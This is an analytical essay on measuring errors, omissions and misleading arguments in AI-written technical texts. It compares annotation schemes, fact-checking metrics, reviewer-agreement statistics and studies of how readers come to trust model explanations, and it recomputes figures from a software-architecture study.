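Of the 517 answers, 52% contained at least one error. Conceptual errors appeared in 54% of these incorrect answers, factual errors in 36%, code errors in 28% and terminology errors in 12%. Among the code errors, 48% involved faulty logic and only 2% involved syntax. Programming tools usually detect syntax errors automatically, but a reviewer has to understand what the code is for to find the others.

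Kabir and colleagues count the encapsulation answer as incorrect because it answers a different question, even though it might contain no false sentences. In the architecture study, such true statements would probably count as helpful. The sentence-level scheme has a separate label for irrelevant sentences, so a reviewer can mark padding without calling it false.

The researchers judged correctness by comparing each ChatGPT answer with the answer the asker had accepted on Stack Overflow, and by consulting documentation, tutorials and blog posts. They recorded disagreement with the accepted answer separately from error. ChatGPT's answer disagreed in some respect in 78% of cases, but many programming problems have several solutions, so a different answer can still be right. A reviewer who finds a mistake in the accepted answer can also mark the same mistake in ChatGPT's answer. The matching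 rule in the architecture study doesn't allow this.

Kabir and colleagues record some omissions by labeling each answer as a whole as comprehensive or not. A comprehensive answer addresses every part of the question and gives a complete solution, and 35% of the answers were not comprehensive. But an answer can earn the label without mentioning any drawback of its solution, as long as the user didn't ask for them. The scheme also doesn't measure severity, so reviewers can label an answer incorrect for either a wrong heading or a program that deletes the wrong files.

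### Physicians' marks and risk levels

For *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), seven annotators with medical degrees or equivalent expertise checked what language models wrote about 20 published hospital cases. The models had put the events of each case in order, interpreted the laboratory results and suggested diagnoses. Annotators highlighted passages of any length, and for each one they chose a type of hallucination from a menu and assigned a risk level.

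Annotators chose from 11 error types. Nine are for content that the case report doesn't support, divided by subject: condition, procedure, medication, time, location, number, name, generic filler words, and anything else. The other two are for statements that contradict the report and for other factual errors. Annotators could also consult medical reference works.

The risk levels run from 0 to 5. At level 2, an error may affect a decision but is unlikely to cause harm. At level 3, it could lead to an inappropriate decision, and at level 5 it could cause severe harm or death. A software team could adapt this scale, but reviewers would need to know how the team plans to use the text. For example, a wrong claim about a default setting may be harmless on a test machine but expose customers' data on a live one.

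The scheme handles omissions badly. In one case, GPT-4o wrote a patient timeline that left out a gastric bypass, a stomach operation from six years earlier. One annotator called the omission crucial because the operation contributed significantly to the diagnosis. The menu had no entry for omissions, so the annotator filed it under "Other Unsupported", the category for miscellaneous errors. Another annotator considered the content accurate but objected that the timeline did not take two earlier doctor's visits into account, and chose "Condition Unsupported". A third chose "Time Unsupported" because findings from the clinic and the emergency department were in the wrong places.

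The annotators recorded missing information under labels for unsupported content, so anyone who counts these labels can't tell how often the model invented something and how often it left something out. Kim and colleagues report that annotators struggled to distinguish real hallucinations from less critical errors, such as a summary with too little detail.

### Checking one claim at a time

Expert reviewers are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *FActScore* (2023) introduced a method that splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and compares every one with a source such as Wikipedia. The score is the text's factual precision:

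factual precision = supported facts / all facts in the text

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, lists three assumptions behind the score: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, every fact is equally important, and the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap. These assumptions suit biographies, for which FActScore was developed, better than they suit technical analyses. Experienced engineers can disagree about whether a cache is worth the trouble, and their published advice often conflicts. A false statement about encryption also matters more than a wrong release date.

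In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) dropped another assumption, that every statement can be checked. Their method extracts only claims about events or states that evidence could confirm or refute, and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim, and a language model compares the claim with up to 10 search results.

How a checker splits sentences into claims can change the score. SAFE, an earlier checker, extracted four claims about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If the museum is mediocre, a single exaggeration produces two unsupported claims out of four, whereas a checker that kept the description together would find one out of one.

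A claim can also be "unsupported" without being false. People checked 320 claims against search results and found support for 55%. The results contradicted only 9 claims (2.8%) and were inconclusive for the remaining 42% or so. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues combined them with the inconclusive claims in one category of 144 claims. Most unsupported claims are thus closer to the architecture study's uncertain arguments than to its misleading ones, and treating the unsupported share as an error rate overestimates the number of errors.

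Technical arguments are also difficult to split. Song and colleagues point out that some statements lose their meaning when split, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for when impeachment is appropriate. The argument for separate .NET processes has the same problem. A checker could confirm that each process has its own memory, but the error was in concluding that this would improve performance. A web search is also unlikely to find evidence about how one team's application performs.

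FActScore ignores omissions, so a model can improve its score by writing less. VeriScore includes a form of recall to prevent this:

recall = the smaller of S / K and 1

S is the number of supported claims in the text, and K is the median number of claims in the answers of all the models being tested. If K is 20, a text with 15 supported claims has a recall of 0.75. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses a version of this measure, with GPT-5 as the checker. The formula only counts claims, so it doesn't show which facts are missing. *Beyond Precision* (2026) objects that K depends on the models being tested. If they all leave out the same drawback, none of them loses recall for it.

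A model can score well on detail and factual precision by giving facts about something other than what was asked. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes an early experiment in which the researchers asked a model "Who is Leon Wildes?" The model replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details about his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and had high factual precision, but it contained almost nothing about Wildes. The researchers therefore added a separate check of relevance and overall quality when they trained their model.

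### One paragraph, four error counts

The invented online shop can show how much the choice of scheme matters. Suppose a model writes a new analysis of the decision to put a cache in front of the product database:

> Pages that customers open often will load faster because the caching software keeps its data in memory. Customer data will be safer because the software encrypts everything it stores and sends by default. The shop will be more robust in many situations. Prices will stay up to date without extra work by the developers.

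This time, the shop's engineers gave faster pages and up-to-date prices as their two reasons for the cache. They were wrong about the prices, because the developers will have to write code that removes old prices from the cache. The claim about encryption is also false. According to the software's public documentation, encryption is off until an administrator turns it on. The paragraph doesn't mention that if the cache fails, every request will go to the database at once and may overload it.

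The table shows a plausible classification under the architecture study's labels, Kabir and colleagues' sentence labels, the physicians' scheme and VeriScore.

| Part of the analysis | Architecture study | Sentence labels | Physicians' scheme | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster pages | Insightful | No error | No mark | 1 claim (data in memory), supported |
| Encryption | Misleading | Factual error | Incorrect fact, risk 3 | 2 claims, both unsupported |
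| "More robust" | Uncertain | No error | Generic wording, risk 0 | No checkable claim |
| Up-to-date prices | Insightful | Factual error | Incorrect fact, risk 3 | No checkable claim |
| Missing: database overload | No label | Answer still comprehensive | No suitable type | Nothing to extract |
| Errors | 1 of 4 arguments | 2 of 4 sentences | 3 passages | 2 of 3 claims |

The error rate is 25% by argument, 50% by sentence and 67% by claim. Kabir and colleagues' main figure is the share of answers with at least one error, which would be 100% for this text. The physicians' marks are harder to turn into a percentage because a highlighted passage can be any length.

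The counts also cover different errors. VeriScore counts the encryption sentence twice, because it makes separate claims about stored and sent data, and finds no claim to check in the sentence about prices. The architecture study gives the model credit for the mistake about prices because the engineers made it too. A reviewer using the sentence labels would find this mistake, but only after looking beyond the engineers' explanation.

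The rate can change even within one scheme. If a reviewer in the architecture study counted the encryption of stored data and of sent data as two arguments, 2 of 5 arguments would be misleading, or 40% instead of 25%. If VeriScore extracted the sentence about prices as a claim, it would find no web evidence about this shop, and 3 of 4 claims would be unsupported.

### Finding what a report leaves out

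None of the four schemes has a separate label for the missing warning about database overload. Some newer methods for evaluating long AI-written reports do check for omissions like this.

The simplest classification is in *DeepTRACE* (2025), which evaluates AI systems that search the web and write answers with citations. An answer to a debated question is one-sided unless it includes statements both for and against. A one-sided answer is also overconfident if it scores 5 out of 5 for confidence. The analysis of the cache would be one-sided, since all four of its sentences favour the cache. So would most plain-prompt analyses in the architecture study, since few discussed a weakness.

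However, this test can't show whether the pros-and-cons template produces better analyses, because the template requires disadvantages and any model that follows it will pass. A model could add that the cache "increases complexity" and pass without mentioning the database overload.

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert-level reports, has broader criteria. They include whether a report presents opposing views without bias towards a position and whether it adequately reviews the side effects of what it proposes. Its completeness criterion also covers requirements that the question only implies. A good evaluator could use these criteria to object to the missing warning, but only after noticing that it was missing.

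Other methods give the evaluator something to compare the text with. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, start from a collection of source texts that should contain all the key information. One of their methods works as follows:

1. A language model splits the answer and the sources into short statements.
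2. It removes source statements that are irrelevant to the user's question.
3. It compares the statements in pairs to find out which ones follow from which.
4. A source statement counts as covered if it follows from something in the answer. Otherwise, it goes on a list of missing statements.

The score is the number of covered statements divided by the total number of covered and missing statements. Suppose guides to caching contain 10 relevant statements, including the warning about overload, and the shop's analysis covers 2. Its score is 0.20, and the shop's engineers also get a list of the 8 missing statements.

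The architecture study defines recall in the same way, but uses the experts' arguments instead of the guides. The shop's engineers didn't mention the overload, so a comparison with the guides can reveal its absence but recall can't.

Dejl and colleagues' method can also detect some one-sided answers. They tested it on sources that contradict each other, where a one-sided answer leaves out the other side's statements. The method suits software design, where published advice often conflicts.

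The pairwise method requires 13,900 comparisons for an answer with 20 statements and sources with 100. A version that takes less computation turns the sources into questions and compares only answers to the same question. In the simplest version, a language model reads everything at once and lists what is missing. The researchers were surprised that this worked well compared with the more complex versions, although it was less robust and its results were less detailed and harder to interpret.

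All three versions depend on the sources. General guides to caching probably cover database overload, but they won't cover the shop's old payment system, which may stop working if it receives an outdated price. Missing statements also count equally once they pass the relevance filter, so the overload warning has the same weight as a minor configuration tip. *Beyond Precision* addresses this second problem by accounting for each fact's importance when it measures recall.

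People can also list in advance what a report must contain. *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, uses around 20 such requirements per task. Fluent reports on the right topic often left out required numbers, dates, sources or edge cases. The shop could likewise require every analysis of a cache to explain what happens when the cache fails. But someone has to think of that requirement first, and an engineer who can list every important drawback has less need for the model's analysis. *LongRecall* (2025) treats evaluating completeness in fully open-ended text as an unsolved problem.

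A report can also mention every important risk and still fail to weigh them. *ReportLogic* (2026) examined reports that had often lost in comparisons of logical quality. One report, about a career decision, listed risks but gave the reader no way to decide whether the long-term gains were worth the short-term costs, given the reader's savings and tolerance for risk. Phrases such as "therefore, in the long run" made the text read smoothly without connecting its parts logically. A model that follows the pros-and-cons template could make the same mistake in Step 4, where it should weigh the two lists. Reviewers in the architecture study would label every correct advantage and disadvantage insightful or helpful, even if the analysis never explained why the advantages mattered more.

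## How reliably people find misleading content

An argument counts as misleading in the architecture study only if a reviewer noticed something wrong with it. Zhou and colleagues first tested their reviewing procedure on 15 analyses, five from each prompting method. Two authors labelled the arguments, compared their labels, and discussed their differences with two more authors until all four agreed on the criteria. One author then labelled the arguments in all 1,500 texts, and the four went through the results and discussed any label they disagreed about.

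The published agreement figures come from the 15 analyses in the pilot. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement between two reviewers, was 0.738 for the four labels ("substantial" by the usual convention) and 0.863 for deciding which arguments matched the experts' ("almost perfect"). Neither figure is a good measure of agreement on the misleading label, because that label is so rare.

### What a kappa of 0.738 allows

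Two reviewers who hand out labels at random will still agree some of the time, and kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of arguments on which the reviewers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The pilot's 15 analyses would have contained about 78 arguments, estimated from the average length for each prompting method in the study's full results. If both reviewers used each label as often as it appears in the final results, the probability that they would both choose a given label by chance is the square of that label's share.

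| Label | Share of all arguments | Expected number among 78 | Chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insightful | 25.7% | 20 | 0.066 |
| Helpful | 67.5% | 53 | 0.456 |
| Uncertain | 4.5% | 3 or 4 | 0.002 |
| Misleading | 2.3% | 2 | 0.001 |

The last column adds up to a p_e of about 0.525, nearly all of it from the helpful label. Solving the formula for p_o gives the actual agreement:

p_o = 0.738 × (1 − 0.525) + 0.525 ≈ 0.876

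The two reviewers agreed on about 68 of the 78 arguments and disagreed on about ten, but only about two of the 78 would be misleading. The reviewers could have each picked two completely different arguments as misleading, and that would explain only four of the ten disagreements. Kappa would be the same if they had picked the same two arguments as misleading and disagreed ten times about which arguments were insightful and which were merely helpful.

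The kappa for matching suggests that not all of the disagreements were harmless in that way. An argument that matches the experts' is insightful by definition, so a disagreement about matching is also a disagreement about the insightful label. By the same calculation, a kappa of 0.863 corresponds to about four such disagreements, which leaves about six. In each of these six, at least one reviewer must have chosen "uncertain" or "misleading", since the only other label left is "helpful". But the two reviewers together would have used those two labels only about 11 times. If at least six of those uses were in dispute, the reviewers agreed on at most two of the arguments that either of them found doubtful or wrong.

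This estimate is rough because the pilot's label shares may have differed from the averages, and the kappa for matching may also have covered expert arguments that the models missed, which would change the count. Still, the reviewers probably agreed least on the labels that matter most for an error rate.

### Agreement on a rare label

A better measure looks at one label at a time:

agreement on "misleading" = 2a / (2a + b + c)

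Here a is the number of arguments that both reviewers labelled misleading, b the number that only the first did, and c the number that only the second did. If both picked the same two arguments, the result is 1. If each picked two and they shared one, it is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5, and with no overlap it is 0.

Even if the reviewers flagged entirely different arguments, they would still agree that 74 of the 78 arguments were not misleading, so a plain percentage would show 95% agreement. The formula excludes those 74 arguments. Kappa calculated only on "misleading" versus "not misleading" also reflects the lack of overlap, at about −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

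However, no formula can give a reliable result from only two misleading arguments. If a reviewer changed their mind about one of them, the result could move from 0.5 to 1. The full set of 1,500 texts is large enough, with 180 misleading arguments among 7,815. A second reviewer could have labelled those 180 again, mixed with a few hundred others and without seeing the existing labels. That would have taken much less time than labelling everything twice, and it would have shown how many of the 180 the second reviewer also found misleading.

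It would also give some idea of how many errors the first reviewer missed, which is harder to learn by checking finished labels. That reviewer, one of the authors, labelled about 5,280 arguments helpful. If 1% of these contained an unnoticed error, there would be about 233 misleading arguments instead of 180. The joint review by four authors probably caught some missed errors, but people who check a label already know the first decision, and they may accept a plausible argument that they would have questioned on their own.

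### Whether the reviewers knew which prompt they were reading

The programmers who rated Maestro's search results were blinded, meaning they didn't know which method had produced each result. Zhou and colleagues don't mention any blinding, and the people who labelled the texts had also designed the prompts.

Hiding the prompting method from reviewers would have been difficult. All five models followed the template's four steps, so their analyses had nearly the same structure, with headings a reviewer would recognise at once. Plain-prompt analyses are almost as easy to recognise because they rarely discuss weaknesses. A reviewer who expects the template to produce more careful texts might accept a doubtful argument, or call it uncertain instead of misleading. There is no sign that this happened, but there were so few misleading arguments that a small number of such decisions could have changed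 the comparison.

One remedy is to copy all the arguments about a decision into a single shuffled list and label them there. This works for a claim that can be checked on its own, like "the software encrypts everything by default". It works less well for the .NET example, where the reviewer needs to see what the rest of the text says, or leaves out, about the overhead of exchanging data. Any disadvantages in the list would also still partly reveal which prompt was used.

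### Programmers and architects as readers

Most people who read a technical analysis don't have the criteria, the time or the expert's rationale for comparison that the researchers in the architecture study had.

Kabir and colleagues had 12 programmers compare ChatGPT's and people's answers to Stack Overflow questions. The programmers overlooked the misinformation in ChatGPT's answers 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answer in 35% of the comparisons, often because it was comprehensive and well written. They could usually spot obvious errors but often missed those they could have found only by running the code or reading the documentation.

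Twelve people are too few for a precise rate, and the answers date from an early version of ChatGPT. The kind of error they missed is more informative than the rate, because a design rationale contains almost nothing that a reader can run to check it. To test whether separate processes make an application faster, an engineer would have to build it both ways and measure the speed of each version.

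Zhou and colleagues also interviewed six developers about how much they trusted such texts. They found the developers by emailing people from the Stack Overflow discussions in their dataset and by posting in software architecture groups on LinkedIn. The developers had between 2 and 25 years of experience in software development, but only one had more than three years in architecture design. Before the interview, each read five cases from the study with the experts' and models' rationales.

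Two of the six said they generally trusted the models' rationales, one trusted them with some caution, and three would trust them only after substantial human review. None would trust them fully without any human check. Their most common reason was that a model can't fully understand what a particular project requires. Two also said that some of the arguments were inaccurate or unreliable, and one of these said the texts were of "mixed quality". The most experienced developer wanted several experts to discuss a rationale, whether a person or a model had written it. *LLMs as Assistants in Software Architecture Design* (2026), which compares models' design decisions with those of human architects, also reports that the architects often disagreed with the models' suggestions or distrusted them, because the models lacked context and were inconsistent.

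Some developers wanted to use the texts despite having little trust in them. Only one would definitely use them in practice, and that developer was among the three who insisted on substantial review. Three others probably would, and two were unsure.

Three of the six wanted to use the models' rationales to understand architectures that their team had no experience with. This is risky because the readers with the most to learn are also the least likely to notice a mistake. One of the three pointed out that the models may have the same gap in their knowledge, particularly for architectures that appeared after the models were trained. Another found the models' texts tiring because they were longer than the experts', and was "somewhat reluctant to read them in full". A template that adds arguments makes the texts even longer, so readers are more likely to skip paragraphs and miss the errors in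 them.

The interviews don't show how well the developers could detect errors. The interviewers asked about their trust and about possible uses, but didn't ask them to mark wrong arguments. The best evidence on error detection comes from experiments in which readers see right and wrong answers without knowing which are which.

### Explanations that persuade

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to decide whether factual claims were true. Some were given search results, and some were given a language model's verdict with an explanation. People with explanations worked much faster than those with search results and were about as accurate overall. But when an explanation was wrong, they tended to believe it.

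The researchers then had the model argue both that the claim was true and that it was false, and showed people both arguments. People relied less on wrong explanations, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who used search results. So showing both sides undid some of the harm caused by one-sided explanations, which people could have avoided by using a search engine.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran an experiment with 308 participants, varying whether a model's answer came with an explanation, with sources, or with an explanation that contradicted itself. Explanations made people rely more on the answer whether it was right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed an inconsistency.

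The result about inconsistencies could matter for the pros-and-cons template. Suppose a model writes in Step 2 that separate processes make an application faster, and in Step 3 that exchanging data between them takes time. Step 3 gives an attentive reader a reason to doubt the claim in Step 2, even if the model never withdraws it. The reader would not have that reason if the model had been given a plain prompt and had written only the first claim.

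Readers also respond to features that have little to do with accuracy. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its default explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve the answers. In *Seeing the reasoning* (2026), an experiment in which 68 people checked facts, correct reasoning increased trust in the model and confidence in the decision, but so did wording that expressed certainty. A model asked for a "detailed design rationale" produces roughly this combination of length and confident wording.

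### Arguments for and against the same answer

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports the closest test of how a list of pros and cons affects a reader. The participants were high school graduates recruited online. Each judged whether DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had correctly answered each of eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for every correct judgement.

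The study used high school graduates because they knew enough physics to follow the explanations but would rarely be able to solve the problems themselves, so they would need the explanations.

The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five conditions:

- The answer alone.
- The answer with the model's full written reasoning.
- The answer with a short summary of that reasoning.
- A one-sided explanation, for which a model had to explain why the answer was correct.
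- A two-sided explanation, for which the same model had to give reasons why the answer might be correct and reasons why it might be incorrect.

Their main measure is false trust, the share of wrong answers among those that participants accepted:

false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
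| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Half of the answers were wrong, so a person who accepted answers by tossing a coin would have a false trust of 50%. Nobody did much better than that. Even with the two-sided explanation, about 40% of the answers people accepted were wrong.

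Palod and colleagues found the highest false trust when participants saw the answer alone, although their introduction says that the full reasoning and the one-sided explanations increased false trust compared with the answer alone. They suggest that participants knew too little to judge a bare answer. The one-sided explanation raised the share of all answers that people accepted from 57.3% to 66.0%, and the additional accepted answers included some wrong ones.

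### Whether the differences exceed chance

The two-sided explanation had the lowest false trust, but the differences are small and so is the experiment. The percentages correspond to 45 wrong answers among 110 accepted ones with the two-sided explanation, 58 among 132 with the one-sided explanation, and 52 among 110 with the answer alone. (They also imply that two of the conditions had usable data from 24 people, not 25.)

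The gap between the two kinds of explanation is 3 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 12 points. If the explanations were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 63% of such experiments. For the 6-point gap between the two-sided explanation and the answer alone, the figure is about 34%. A chi-square test of all five conditions together gives 90%. Researchers usually want a figure below 5% before they treat a difference as real.

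Even these calculations are generous, because they treat all judgements as independent. Each participant made eight judgements, and a trusting person will accept most answers in any condition. Four of the eight problems were also the same for everyone, so an unusually persuasive explanation of one of them could affect a whole condition. Palod and colleagues describe some of the effects as significant but don't report a test.

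Two-sided explanations may still help. An experiment would need roughly 200 people in each condition to reliably detect a difference of 6 points, and more than 800 to detect one of 3 points. Si, Goyal and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when they read both sides, which makes a real effect more likely than it would seem from this experiment alone.

### More discerning or just more sceptical

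Even if the percentages are right, they could mean either that readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones or that they just accepted fewer answers.

Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right ones measures how well people tell the two apart. Someone who can't tell them apart scores 0, however trusting or suspicious they are. The difference is 6 percentage points for the answer alone, 15 for the summary, 16 for the one-sided explanation, and 21 for both the two-sided explanation and the full reasoning.

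People told right answers from wrong ones equally well with the two-sided explanation and with the full reasoning, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation genuinely improves this ability. Those who read the full reasoning accepted more answers, both right and wrong, than those who read the two-sided explanation. The case for the two-sided explanation is stronger when it is compared with the answer alone. Participants accepted 57.3% of the answers in both conditions, but more of the accepted answers were right with the two-sided explanation.

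Which format is preferable depends on how often the model is wrong. The researchers set the error rate at 50% because readers of a nearly perfect model would be right most of the time without thinking. In general, if w is the share of wrong answers, m the share of those that readers accept, and c the share of right answers that they accept, then:

false trust = w × m / (w × m + (1 − w) × c)

With w at 0.5, this gives the published 41% for the two-sided explanation and 44% for the one-sided one. If only one answer in ten were wrong and readers behaved the same way, the figures would fall to about 7% and 8%, and the difference would almost disappear. Scepticism would also do more harm, because readers of the two-sided explanation reject about a third of the right answers. They would judge 66% of all answers correctly, compared with 71% for readers of the one-sided explanation.

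Readers would probably become more trusting if they noticed that a model was usually right, so the exact numbers wouldn't hold. But the misleading share is about 2% in the architecture study, compared with 50% in this experiment. When nearly every argument in a text is correct, more suspicious readers will mostly doubt correct arguments. The extra suspicion can still be worthwhile if a single false claim about encryption would do more harm than an hour of unnecessary checking.

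*To Rely or Not to Rely?*, by Bo, Wan and Anderson, found a similar trade-off with other interventions. According to Palod and colleagues, these made people rely less on a model's wrong advice but did not make their reliance more appropriate overall.

### Who benefits from the other side

Before they saw the model's answer, participants said whether they knew how to solve the problem. Among those who thought they might solve it with more time, the two-sided explanation had the best results, with 64.0% correct judgements and a false trust rate of 35.7%. With the answer alone, these figures were 47.4% and 51.0%.

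People who couldn't solve the problem did slightly better when they read the full reasoning than when they read the two-sided explanation, with 58.9% correct judgements against 56.7% and false trust of 43.9% against 45.9%. Among those who said they knew the answer, people who read both sides judged only 61.5% of answers correctly, compared with 80.0% for people who saw only the answer. These last groups were very small (61.5% is what 8 correct judgements out of 13 would give), so the difference may be due to chance. Still, reading a list of objections could plausibly lead someone to abandon a correct judgement.

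An engineer who reads a design rationale will often resemble the people in the middle group, who know the field but haven't solved this particular problem. The three developers who wanted to learn about unfamiliar architectures would be closer to the people who couldn't solve the problem, for whom the advantage of reading both sides was less clear.

After each problem, participants said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They found the one-sided explanation helpful most often, in 83.0% of cases, although a different model had written it afterwards and it did not reflect how DeepSeek R1 reached its answer. They found the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of cases. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%,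 compared with 66.7%). Asking developers whether an analysis was useful would therefore be a poor way to find out whether it misled them.

### Objections to the answer and drawbacks of the design

In one exam problem, the model evaluated an integral correctly, but the two-sided explanation still had to include reasons the answer might be wrong. It listed three possible mistakes, none of which had occurred: misapplying the symmetry rule, forgetting a factor of one half, and getting a sign wrong in a later step. A model can write such a list for any answer, so the list only helps readers if the objections are more convincing when the answer is wrong.

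The pros-and-cons template prompts for disadvantages of the design rather than reasons to doubt the analysis. In the invented example of the online shop, a model wrote that the caching software encrypts everything by default. One disadvantage listed under the template might be that the cache is one more system to maintain. This is true and useful, but it does not correct the false claim about encryption. An explanation of the kind that Palod and colleagues tested would have had to give a reason to doubt the claim itself, perhaps that an administrator has to turn encryption on first.

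Participants in the experiment also had to reach their own verdict after reading both sides, while the template's texts end with a conclusion in favour of the design. Readers who skim may go straight to that conclusion. Nobody seems to have tested whether a list of drawbacks makes readers more careful when a confident recommendation follows.

Helping readers is different from reducing the model's errors. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, exactly half of the answers were wrong in every condition, so any improvement came from the readers. The architecture study counts errors in the texts but doesn't measure what readers believe afterwards. A template could lead a model to write fewer false arguments but make them more persuasive, so that readers catch a smaller share of them. It could also help readers notice errors without changing how many there are.

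A single count can mix the two effects. If reading the disadvantages helps a reviewer see that one of the advantages is wrong, the reviewer will find more errors in the template's texts than in equally flawed texts from the plain prompt, and the template will look worse than it is. It will look better than it is if the orderly structure makes the reviewer less suspicious. An agreement figure from 15 analyses can't rule out either possibility.

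### Automatic detectors

Software also has trouble finding misleading content reliably. Some programs try to detect hallucinations from signs of uncertainty in the model, such as low probabilities for the words it wrote, different answers across several attempts at the same question, or internal activity similar to that seen during known errors.

Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested hallucination detectors in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*. They compared ordinary prompts with several kinds of chain-of-thought prompt, on conventional chat models and reasoning models. Chain-of-thought prompts reduced the number of hallucinations. They also changed the models' internal activity and the probabilities they assigned to words, which made many detectors less effective.

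If a model has written a wrong intermediate step, it may give the wrong conclusion a high probability because that conclusion follows from the text so far. A detector that checks for low probability at the conclusion would then miss the error.

A step-by-step prompt can reduce hallucinations but also make them harder to detect, so the number that reach the reader without a warning can rise or fall. Suppose that 10 out of 100 answers to a plain prompt contain a hallucination and a detector catches 7 of them, leaving 3 undetected. With a step-by-step prompt, only 8 answers contain a hallucination, but the detector catches 4, leaving 4 undetected.

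Checkers that compare a text with outside evidence, as VeriScore does with search results, don't use these internal signs, so they shouldn't have the same problem. A team that uses a detector based on the model's own uncertainty would need to retest it after switching to a pros-and-cons template, because fewer warnings could mean that the texts have improved or that the detector has stopped detecting problems.

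## Did the template reduce misleading arguments?

The pros-and-cons template lowered the share of arguments that were misleading but barely changed their number. On average, reviewers in the architecture study labelled 3.24% of the arguments misleading with the plain prompt, 2.33% with the template and 1.59% with the agents. Each method produced 500 analyses, and the total number of misleading arguments fell only from 71 with the plain prompt to 67 with the template.

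| Model | Misleading, plain prompt | Misleading, template |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 12 of 441 (2.72%) | 9 of 483 (1.86%) |
| gpt-4-0613 | 8 of 553 (1.45%) | 7 of 614 (1.14%) |
| gemini-1.0-pro | 14 of 438 (3.20%) | 18 of 578 (3.11%) |
| llama3-8B | 20 of 399 (5.01%) | 18 of 562 (3.20%) |
| mistral-7B | 17 of 444 (3.83%) | 15 of 646 (2.32%) |
| All five | 71 of 2,275 (3.12%) | 67 of 2,883 (2.32%) |

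The share of arguments labelled misleading fell for all five models. The number fell by one to three for four of them and rose from 14 to 18 for gemini-1.0-pro. That model's share still fell slightly because it wrote 140 more arguments, but it would have risen if one more argument had been labelled misleading. The number fell most for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in the .NET example. The total for the other four models fell from 59 to 58.

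With the template, mistral-7B's share was 2.32% (15 of 646). The study's table gives 3.32%, which is a misprint. The published average of 2.33% confirms this, because it would be 2.53% if 3.32% were correct. The share therefore fell by one and a half percentage points, not the half point that the printed figure implies.

Zhou and colleagues report that the number of helpful arguments rose by 36.3% and their share by 7.7%. For misleading arguments, they emphasise the 28% fall in share, although the number fell by less than 6%.

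The published averages give each model equal weight. Pooling the arguments of all five models gives a misleading share of 3.12% for the plain prompt, 2.32% for the template and 1.58% for the agents (42 of 2,657). The plain prompt's pooled share is slightly lower than its average because llama3-8B, which had the highest share, wrote the fewest arguments. Zhou and colleagues don't report pooled shares, so these figures and the calculations that follow from them are based on their published counts.

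### Fewer errors or longer texts

The share of misleading arguments can fall because a text contains fewer of them or because it contains more arguments that aren't misleading. To separate the two, suppose the template had prevented no errors and the models had only added 608 arguments, none of them misleading.

| | Misleading arguments | All arguments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 71 | 2,275 | 3.12% |
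| Same errors, longer texts | 71 | 2,883 | 2.46% |
| Template | 67 | 2,883 | 2.32% |

The share of misleading arguments fell by 0.80 percentage points. The longer texts, which contain more arguments, account for 0.66 points (83%) of the fall, and the four fewer misleading arguments account for the other 0.14. Subtracting the four misleading arguments before adding the extra arguments changes the part due to length only slightly, to 78%.

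For the agents, by contrast, most of the fall came from fewer misleading arguments. They wrote 2,657 arguments, 382 more than the models did with the plain prompt. If 71 had been misleading, as with the plain prompt, the share would have been 2.67%, but it was 1.58%. Longer texts therefore account for about 0.45 points of the fall, and fewer misleading arguments for 1.09 points, or roughly 70%. This is what one would expect if the agent that reviews each draft analysis catches some errors, although the counts aren't enough to tell which agent was responsible.

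At these rates, a team would have to use the template on about 125 decisions to avoid one misleading argument, compared with about 17 decisions for the agents. But the agents can make up to 20 calls to the model per analysis, so avoiding one misleading argument with them could require more than 300 additional calls.

It may seem unfair to treat the added arguments as padding, because a model that writes more would normally make more mistakes. At the plain prompt's error rate, 90 of the template's 2,883 arguments would have been misleading, but the reviewers found 67. By this reckoning, the template avoided 23 misleading arguments rather than four.

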